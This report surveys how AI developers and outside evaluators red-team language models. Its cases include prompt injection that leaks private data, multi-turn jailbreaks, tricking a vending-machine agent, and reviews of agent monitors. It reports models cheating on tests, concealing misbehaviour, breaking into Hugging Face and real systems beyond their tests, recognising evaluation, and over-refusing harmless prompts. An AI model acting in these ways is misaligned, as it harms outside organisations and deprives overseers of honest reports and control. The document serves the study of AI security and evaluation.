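Most of the people in these interviews did not name their employers, but several large AI developers have publicly described their own red teams. Their accounts help show who attacks, who repairs and who checks the repair, but they are much weaker evidence about which arrangement works best. Each company chose which tests and figures to publish, and none has published a comparison group, such as a similar model defended by teams arranged differently. If attacks on a company's new model succeed less often, the cause could be the arrangement, a better model or more work.

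The table summarises what five of the companies have published about their arrangements. A dash means their accounts don't settle the point. Some entries for Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA are based on accounts from 2023 or 2024, so those companies may have reorganised since.

| Company | Who attacks | Who repairs | Who tests again | Where the attackers sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A central AI red team, and product teams | Training and product teams | The red team in later rounds; engineers with automated tests | Outside the teams that train models |
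| Google | A security red team for products; DeepMind researchers for Gemini | Product teams; the same DeepMind researchers | An automated system at DeepMind | With Google's other red teams; in DeepMind's security research |
| NVIDIA | One team of security staff and data scientists | – (the red team helps) | – | Information security |
| Anthropic | Several teams | Safeguards staff, and some of the attackers | – | Policy, Safeguards and research |
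| OpenAI | An AI model, plus people inside and outside | Staff who train the next model | The same AI model, plus people | – |

### A central red team and its limits

Microsoft formally set up its AI red team in 2018. Microsoft says that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours attacking its Bing chatbot before its release in 2023.

The central team now concentrates on new and high-impact systems. It ran more than 100 operations in 2025, up about 50% from 2024, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Product teams assess their own systems against company-wide requirements, and other central staff run automated measurements.

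Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The count of red-team operations covers a different period, and one operation may cover several features, but the red team is very unlikely to have attacked more than a small share of them. For most releases, the product's own developers probably tried harder than anyone else to break it.

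MAI-Image-1, a model that generates images from text, is one example. Its developers picked the main risks themselves: explicit violence, nudity and harm to children. They first tested the model without filters, and it produced some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks. They then switched on filters for prompts and images, tested again, and added more detectors for the borderline cases that still got through. After testing on a public benchmark, they made the system block more images that might show children, accepting that it would also block some harmless ones.

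One group therefore chose the risks, ran the tests, made the repairs and tested again. For the next version, MAI-Image-2, people reviewed more than 2,000 generated images, found very few that might be harmful and rated the risk as low. Microsoft describes the remaining cases as ambiguous but does not give an attack success rate for them, so it is hard to tell how well the filters would withstand a determined attacker. After the first model came out, the developers also built their own testing platform to complement the central tests.

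### The break-fix cycle step by step

Microsoft's most detailed account of attackers and defenders working in turns is *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). The Phi-3 models were small language models, the smallest of which could run on a phone. Microsoft repeated five steps several times:

1. The training team gathered examples of safe behaviour. It adapted public datasets and made new ones for problems the red team had reported.
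2. It trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones.
3. It ran automated tests on different versions of the model and shortlisted the best.
4. The central red team attacked the shortlisted versions.
5. The red team's findings and the test scores showed which weaknesses the next round of training should address.

The company's red team worked independently of its training team. The red team took its categories of harm from company policy, not from the training data, so it could notice a kind of harm that the training team had left out.

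The red team imitated ordinary users who ask directly for harmful content and moderately skilled attackers who try known jailbreaks. It tested single messages and longer conversations. Software sent many of the prompts and scored the answers, and the red team checked the scores by hand.

After several rounds, the models gave an average of 75 per cent fewer harmful answers to a set of the red team's prompts. But the red team's reports had helped shape the training data, so this figure partly measures whether the training team had fixed the problems in those reports. A new red team with its own prompts might have found a smaller improvement.

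Microsoft also says that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training usually can. This is plausible, but the published comparison covers only the models before the first round and after the last, so it doesn't show how much each round added or what a single round with all the same data would have achieved.

The result looks more modest beside other companies' models. In Microsoft's own automated jailbreak test, the three Phi-3 models gave an at least slightly harmful answer 10.7 to 12.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 to 15.6 per cent for models from Mistral, Google and Meta.

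The repairs may also have made the models refuse more harmless prompts. On XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, Phi-3-small refused 96.5 per cent of the harmful prompts but also 26.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79 and 12.4 per cent. Meta's Llama 3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and only 2.4 per cent of the harmless ones. A red team that looks only for harmful answers won't notice that a model has become too cautious, so the defenders have to measure this separately, as Microsoft did.

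In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5, a set of models that could handle more languages. Fluent speakers attacked one of them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It usually refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks, but a role-playing attack spread over several messages produced harmful content in all four languages. The cycle had evidently not dealt with this attack even in English, the only language in which the red team had tested the original Phi-3 models.

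### Who tests the repair

A central red team that runs about 100 operations a year can't retest a product every time an engineer changes it. In May 2026 Microsoft released a partial solution, RAMPART, which its *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents as a way to turn red-team findings into lasting tests. Developers write an attack as a test, and the software runs it automatically whenever someone changes the code. The red team created the tool and Microsoft used it internally before releasing it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

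With RAMPART, once attackers find a flaw, defenders can test the repair as often as they like. Engineers learn within minutes or hours if an old flaw has come back. The contracted red teamers Singh and colleagues interviewed had no comparable way to find out whether anyone had fixed the flaws they found.

A stored attack is a static test, so an engineer can fix the exact case it covers and leave a close variant working, as happened with Circuit Breakers. Siva Kumar of Microsoft's red team told IT Brew that RAMPART also lets red teamers vary their simulated attacks. This should help with close variants, but it is less likely to help with attacks nobody has thought of yet, so the red team still has to return from time to time.

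Google's red team recommends that attackers who develop a new technique also try it on systems they have already tested (Fabian and Crisp, 2023, *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*).

### Mixed teams and purple teams

In that account, Google had a dedicated AI red team that included experts on AI and worked closely with its older security red team. Google used "red teaming" to mean simulating a complete attack by a particular kind of enemy. Engineers who built AI products were supposed to do the narrower work of looking for prompts that produced bad results. The red team learned about real attackers from Google's threat-intelligence staff and about new attacks from researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

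Fabian and Crisp call the red team a "sparring partner" for Google's defence teams, which could use the red team's exercises to practise responding to a real attack. The attackers and defenders were separate, but the attackers were supposed to improve the defenders' performance as well as measure it.

DeepMind went further and had a joint team called ReBl, short for red/blue, according to *AI red teaming tradecraft*, slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues for a 2023 DEF CON talk. The slides don't cover how its members divided attack and defence, or whether the same person did both. They do include one practical way to connect the two, which is for the organisers of an exercise to decide who will make the repairs before anyone attacks. Such a rule could have helped the US aviation authority's red team in the 1990s, when it kept reporting flaws that nobody had to fix.

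NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, describes its red team as a single team of offensive security professionals and data scientists in the information security department. The team finds risks and helps to reduce them. NVIDIA acknowledges that different teams could handle different parts of a test, with security staff looking for ordinary software flaws, machine-learning researchers attacking the model and responsible-AI staff looking for harmful uses. However, NVIDIA prefers to put these people on the same team or on neighbouring ones.

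As evidence that its mixed team works, NVIDIA says that its security staff have contributed to academic papers and its data scientists have received credit for finding software vulnerabilities. Team members evidently learned some of each other's skills, which would be harder if they were split by profession. But NVIDIA doesn't say how many flaws the mixed team found, or how that compares with what separate teams would have found. The account also dates from 2023 or earlier, since CSET discussed it that year.

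In December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools for developers. It named the project after purple teaming, arguing that generative AI needs both attack and defence. The first release contained CyberSecEval, which tests whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and Llama Guard, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. Meta later added PromptGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke.

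Purple Llama put tools for attack and defence in one package, but using it doesn't require attackers and defenders to work together. A developer could give the tests to one team and the filters to another, and the two might never meet. The project therefore promotes purple teaming more than it shows how a company does it.

Anthropic has attackers in several parts of the company, and some of them also defend. Its Frontier Red Team is part of the Policy organisation, according to an Anthropic job advertisement. The team studies what advanced AI systems can do and builds defences against the dangers. In 2026 it has focused on highly autonomous systems and systems that improve themselves.

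Anthropic's Safeguards organisation builds the safety mechanisms around the company's products and also has its own attackers. In another job advertisement, *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, the company seeks someone to find weaknesses across its products before criminals do. A Safeguards Research Team works on resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming and monitoring. Anthropic says this team works closely with the rest of Safeguards, so the people who study attacks have direct contact with those who run the defences.

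Anthropic also has a team that attacks its alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Evan Hubinger introduced this alignment stress-testing team in January 2024. It looks for ways in which Anthropic's own alignment methods and tests could fail, whereas the Safeguards engineers attack products.

Job advertisements and announcements describe what a company wants its staff to do, but not how well they do it or what happens when they disagree. Anthropic could have its Frontier Red Team and its Safeguards red teamers attack the same filter with the same access and budget, to see whether people further from the defenders find different flaws.

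### One group at Google DeepMind

The fullest published example of one group doing both jobs is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), in which Shi, Lin and colleagues describe their work on Gemini, Google's family of language models. All fourteen worked at Google DeepMind, and the paper's list of contributions shows that several worked on both attack and defence. Lin, for example, designed the data for the attacks, ran attacks and invented new defences.

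In their tests, a user asked an AI assistant to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contained a hidden instruction. The instruction told the assistant to pass on private information from the conversation, such as an invented passport number. The attack counted as a success only if the assistant used a tool to send the right information to the attacker.

Three automated attackers, TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, generated the instructions, checked the results and tried again. In every scenario, at least one of them succeeded in more than 70 per cent of cases against Gemini 2.0 without special defences. The researchers tested the model without the extra protections in Google's products.

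The researchers then used the attackers to help train the next model, Gemini 2.5. The attackers produced many thousands of successful hidden instructions. For each one, the researchers generated a response in which the model ignored the instruction and did what the user had asked, and they trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They trained it with the email tool but not the calendar tool, so that the calendar tests would show whether the defence worked in an unfamiliar setting.

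| Scenario | Attacker | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell by a little over half, from about 89 to 42 per cent. The reduction of about 47 per cent that Shi and colleagues report is the difference in percentage points. The defence partly carried over to the calendar, where two of the attackers did much worse than before but TAP, the strongest, was barely affected.

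Gemini 2.5 had done much better on a static test before the adaptive ones. The researchers tried 1,799 prompts whose hidden instructions they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent against Gemini 2.5, a reduction of about 80 per cent. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5 if they had stopped there. Microsoft reported a similar reduction of 75 per cent for Phi-3 on a set of existing prompts, and an adaptive attack might have made that improvement look smaller too.

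This is good evidence that people can test their own defence severely and publish an embarrassing result. Some of these researchers had a lot of practice at attacking, since Nasr and Sitawarin also took part in the re-test of twelve defences. Specialists in breaking models may be much better than an ordinary product team at criticising their own work.

Even so, the comparison can't show how much the training helped. Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, and the published table has no version of Gemini 2.5 without the training. The researchers suspect that the new model's greater ability weakened the defence, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

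The researchers also tried the simpler defence of warning the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, this warning alone cut TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8 per cent. Combined with the training in Gemini 2.5, it cut the figure to 6.2 per cent, so most of the reduction came from the warning. But the warning might also stop an assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the researchers expect it to work less well against attacks with several steps.

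Adaptive attacks, which are developed against a particular defence, weren't always stronger than attacks developed without it. The researchers tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against each of the three attackers, and in 8 of the 24 cases the non-adaptive attack did better. The defence may have given the automated attacker confusing feedback without making the model secure. A team that tests its own work should therefore try old attacks as well as new ones.

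DeepMind runs these automated attacks continuously against past, present and future versions of Gemini, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes an internal team that constantly attacks the model. Constant attacks make sense if prompt injection has no final solution, and Google's security staff still held that view a year later in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

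### GPT-Red: attack as part of training

In 2024 OpenAI tested its models using internal teams, outside experts and automated systems (Ahmad, *Red Teaming AI Systems*, 2024). The company has since made its automated testing much stronger. *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind.

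DeepMind's attackers were methods that searched for a good attack on a given model, whereas GPT-Red learned to attack by practising against opponents that were also learning. OpenAI built a large set of realistic scenarios and specified for each one what the attacker controlled, such as a web page or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked, and the defending models earned one when they resisted it and still completed the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

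The second part of the defenders' reward discourages needless refusals. OpenAI reports that the trained models kept their normal abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

By the end of this training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, a product model. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train each major model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red to the public because criminals could use such a capable attacker.

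This break-fix cycle is the furthest any of these companies has gone towards one group, and nobody in it has to write a report, wait for a meeting or persuade a senior engineer. It also removes one of the main arguments for separation. GPT-Red's reward depended only on successful attacks, so nobody could press it to go easy on the defenders, as happened to P7 in China. But people still choose the scenarios and define success, so a company could get a good result by leaving out the hard cases.

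The reported gains are large. On OpenAI's hardest test of "direct" prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. (OpenAI does not define the term, but Shi and colleagues use it for attacks that the user enters, rather than those hidden in outside material.) An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but now succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on that model.

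OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people by having both propose attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the people in 13 per cent. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues had the opposite result, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or how many attempts each side had.

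GPT-Red can also attack products that OpenAI did not build. Andon Labs, an AI company, had made an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation in which it could see what the agent did, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, but the agent was outside the training loop, so people had to fix them. New safeguards were still being tested in July.

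### When attacker and defender learn the same blind spots

The figure of 0.05 per cent measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists GPT-Red, the attacker that helped to train it. OpenAI tested the model on scenarios that were not in the training, but with the same attacker. If GPT-Red never uses a certain kind of attack, the defending model doesn't learn to resist it, and the test doesn't reveal the gap.

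A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Let c be the share of real attacks that resemble something GPT-Red would try, m the success rate of those attacks and u the success rate of all the others. The overall success rate is then:

c·m + (1 − c)·u

Suppose GPT-Red covers 90 per cent of real attacks, and these succeed 0.05 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent succeed 20 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2 per cent, which is 40 times the measured rate. More training against GPT-Red could cut the measured rate to zero, and the overall rate would still be about 2 per cent. A persistent attacker would succeed more often than this by concentrating on the attacks that GPT-Red had missed.

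There are some reasons to think the problem is real. OpenAI's earlier account, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, says that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. DeepMind used the same three attack methods to train and to test Gemini 2.5, and Shi and colleagues say they can't quantify its protection against unknown attacks. Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same company share errors is another reason.

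OpenAI's method should reduce the risk. GPT-Red trained against a varied set of defenders, had to find new attacks as the defenders improved, and did well in scenarios and against systems it had not seen before. It also discovered at least one class of attack that was new to OpenAI. These results don't show how much GPT-Red misses, because OpenAI can count only the attacks that someone has found.

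GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and people in 13 per cent, but OpenAI hasn't published how many scenarios both succeeded in. If people succeeded only where GPT-Red also did, they added nothing, and the two together covered 84 per cent. If people succeeded only where GPT-Red failed, the two together covered 97 per cent. The overlap would be more useful than the two success rates for deciding whether to keep human red teamers.

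OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red. To detect shared blind spots, it would need to keep some of their attacks out of the training data until it had tested the finished model. It can use each set of attacks for this test only once, because after it trains a model on them, they no longer show how that model handles new attacks.

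## How outside organisations have tested developers' systems

OpenAI needs fresh attacks to check for blind spots, and it can get them from people outside the company. Outside testers differ widely in what they are allowed to see and what they are allowed to say about it. The table gives the usual conditions for five kinds of outside tester, based mostly on tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2025 and 2026.

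| Outsider | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Who repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | The developer | The developer | Set by contract; sometimes unreleased models with weakened safeguards | Often only the developer | The developer, sometimes with the contractor's help |
| Embedded assessor | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Agreed models, training records, code and staff | The assessor, after the developer has removed confidential material | The developer |
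| Government institute | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | Public and unreleased models, early versions of safeguards | Both | The developer |
| Rival developer | The two companies, by agreement | Each pays its own staff | The other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Both | The company whose model it is |
| Uninvited tester | Nobody | The tester or its funders | Usually the public product | The tester | The developer, if it wants to |

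An embedded assessor works inside the developer for weeks or months, with some of the access an employee would have. An uninvited tester sees much less but can publish without asking anyone. Neither can make the developer fix the problems they find.

### A public ranking of safeguards

FAR.AI, a research organisation run by Adam Gleave, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the team broke known jailbreaks down into their basic parts and built software to recombine them. This produced about 1,500 attacks, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The software made some combinations at random,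 and for others a FAR.AI expert steered it towards techniques that seemed likely to work together. The team tested all four models with the same attacks under the same conditions.

An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if the model complied, stayed relevant to the attacker's goal and covered the points on a checklist for that goal. Older scoring methods often checked only whether the answer opened agreeably. OpenAI now trains its models to give harmless answers to many dangerous questions, and such methods would wrongly count these answers as jailbreaks.

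| Model | Universal jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Found | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Found | $58 for one that worked in every field tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI found hundreds of these jailbreaks for the two weaker models. Some used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

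FAR.AI found no successful attack, so the $14,000 is an estimate of the least an attacker would need to spend. The test could also have missed attacks that work. If one possible combination in 500 were a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI had drawn all 1,500 attacks at random, it would still have found none about 5 per cent of the time (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is only a rough guide because an expert chose some of the attacks, and it does not cover attacks that the software could not build.

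FAR.AI also deliberately left out adaptive attacks, so the leaderboard is close to a static test. It describes the result as a minimum that any model should meet. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences with adaptive attacks, so "none found" does not show that none exist. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is still useful because FAR.AI's attacks did not come from GPT-Red, the attacker that helped to train Sol. Sol evidently learned to resist more than the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce. It is unclear how much more, since OpenAI could easily have trained Sol on many of the same public jailbreaks that FAR.AI used.

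A company's own red team would have struggled to produce this ranking, because developers had mostly compared each new model with their own previous one. That comparison shows whether a model has improved, but not whether it is worse than other developers' models. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against, and it has published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" based on those defences. Gemini and Grok held up quite well on biology but much worse on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Gleave thinks this is partly because all the developers started with biology, and partly because dangerous questions are easier to tell from innocent ones in that field. If so, Google and xAI know how to build stronger safeguards but have not yet extended them to other fields.

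Comparing companies does not oblige any of them to act. Gleave told the podcast that FAR.AI had reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer and was told, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." Another developer, shown the same kind of result, called it "P0", the label software companies use for their most urgent work. He did not name either company, and the first may have had reasons he left out. FAR.AI was equally independent both times, so the difference lay in what the developers chose to do. Gleave wants developers to share a common scale of severity, which would at least make such a refusal harder to defend.

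### Rivals and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in June and early July 2025, and each published its findings in August. Companies do much of this research privately and publish it late or never, which Anthropic argued can create blind spots. OpenAI ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and presented the results alongside those of four of its own models. VentureBeat reported that both companies' reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

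A rival's staff know how to attack a model and have a strong incentive to find its flaws, but this exchange had weaknesses as a test. Either company could have refused to take part, and each knew that a harsh report might provoke one in return. Each used tests it had probably run while developing its own models, which would have given those models an advantage. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's and had reached Claude only through the public API, the interface outside programmers use. Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards around their models for the tests, so the results are a better guide to the models than to the finished products.

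Government institutes have had more access. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with two of them, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and described their work on its systems in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought the product's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

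Security researchers who knew nothing about prompt injection would probably have agreed with OpenAI's engineers, and machine-learning researchers might never have found the two software flaws. The case therefore supports putting both kinds of researcher on the red team, as Sinha and colleagues recommend. It also shows that an outside team need not slow repairs much if the developer takes its report seriously.

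The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and "helpful-only" models, which the company has not trained to refuse. With these models, testers can test whether a filter works without the model's own refusals. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its filters in the same period. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that one universal jailbreak the institutes found had led it to redesign how its safeguards fit together, rather than patch only that flaw.

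The institutes can also publish their own results. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that simulate how a model might behave if an AI company used it to help with safety research. The tests are part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. Taxpayers fund this work, so the institute doesn't rely on Anthropic for contracts. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the institute needs Anthropic's goodwill to get access to anything the public can't use.

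### Assessors inside OpenAI

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before a release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names the two government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) as testers. They tested early versions of OpenAI's o3 model.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model is not enough. A model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by sending prompts. Models also often recognise that they are being tested. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo declined to give a formal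 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work.

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent assessors access similar to an employee's. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) outline what each organisation will do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

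| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may question |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run; a second assessment, of the monitors, still needs an agreed scope |
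| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These assessors do more than attack systems. Apollo, for example, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their controls, that strong tests and red teaming do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has tried it while in use inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the second claim calls for a red team in the usual sense. Checking the other three requires training data, logs and monitoring records, which no attacker outside the company would have.

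Goodfire's work is closer to defence. Its researchers will help OpenAI's staff find and correct problems during training, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Its help may be very valuable, but Goodfire is not an independent check on the models it helps to improve.

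These publication terms are better than those of a pilot earlier in the year. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by staff, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The two organisations could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the repairs.

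Under the November agreement, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits essential. Readers should then know that some evidence is missing, even if they cannot check the evidence themselves.

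Critics doubt that this is what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of a team and choose which employees the team speaks to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondered why they had to negotiate at all after Altman's promise.

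By early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, had complained publicly that OpenAI was now limiting the whole assessment to one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said that the assessors had access to staff and to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

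It is too early to say who is right, but the dispute shows how a developer can give assessors a lot of knowledge while keeping control of what they study. When a European bank is tested, a public authority has to approve the plan. Apollo has no such authority to appeal to, so its main leverage is the right to tell the public what it could not see.

### How access changes a verdict

METR's (2026) test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how much an outside judgement can depend on what the developer shares. METR focused on what the model could do, because it thought limited ability was a more important barrier to catastrophe than the model's character. It judged Sol's character from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI had told it about, which showed that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI had noticed and reported these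 faults, it would probably notice worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

METR's confidence in OpenAI's ability to spot trouble rested on the cases that OpenAI had spotted, so that inference works only if the worse faults are about as easy to see. METR noted that Sol's faults were fairly overt, and a model that hid its aims more carefully might leave much less for OpenAI to find. OpenAI's monitoring then failed in July. Epoch AI recounts that Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

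According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. More access would have helped only if they had also had more time or people.

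In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

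METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an independent reviewer who had read only the published report would therefore have overrated the monitoring. METR can't know what it would have concluded from material that Anthropic did not show it.

### A vendor that sells both attack and defence

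Gray Swan, an AI security company, sells tools for both defence and attack. Cygnal protects AI systems while they are in use, and Shade continuously attacks them. Both tools draw on Arena, where red teamers look for new weaknesses. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* puts the number of red teamers at more than 23,000.

Because Gray Swan combines the two roles, when someone in Arena discovers a new attack it can test its clients for the weakness and update its protection without waiting for another company's report. But it has a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses that Cygnal protects against. If a client uses Shade to check Cygnal, Gray Swan supplies both the test and the product being tested, and both may miss an attack that nobody in Arena has thought of. The client could avoid this by having a different red team test Cygnal.

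Gray Swan's links with OpenAI also create a potential conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that every major frontier lab trusts its security, which would include OpenAI. Kolter could therefore have to judge safety work that his own company contributed to, or safeguards that compete with its products.

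When OpenAI announced in 2024 that Kolter was joining its board, it disclosed his role at Gray Swan, where he was then chief technical adviser. Disclosure lets outsiders take the interest into account, but to remove it, Kolter would have to stand aside whenever the committee considered Gray Swan's tests or products. Nothing here shows that the interest has influenced a decision, and few people understand attacks on language models as well as he does.

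### When tests reached real systems

Separate organisations can also misunderstand each other about who is keeping a test safe. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. It reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). All three incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, and Anthropic said a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

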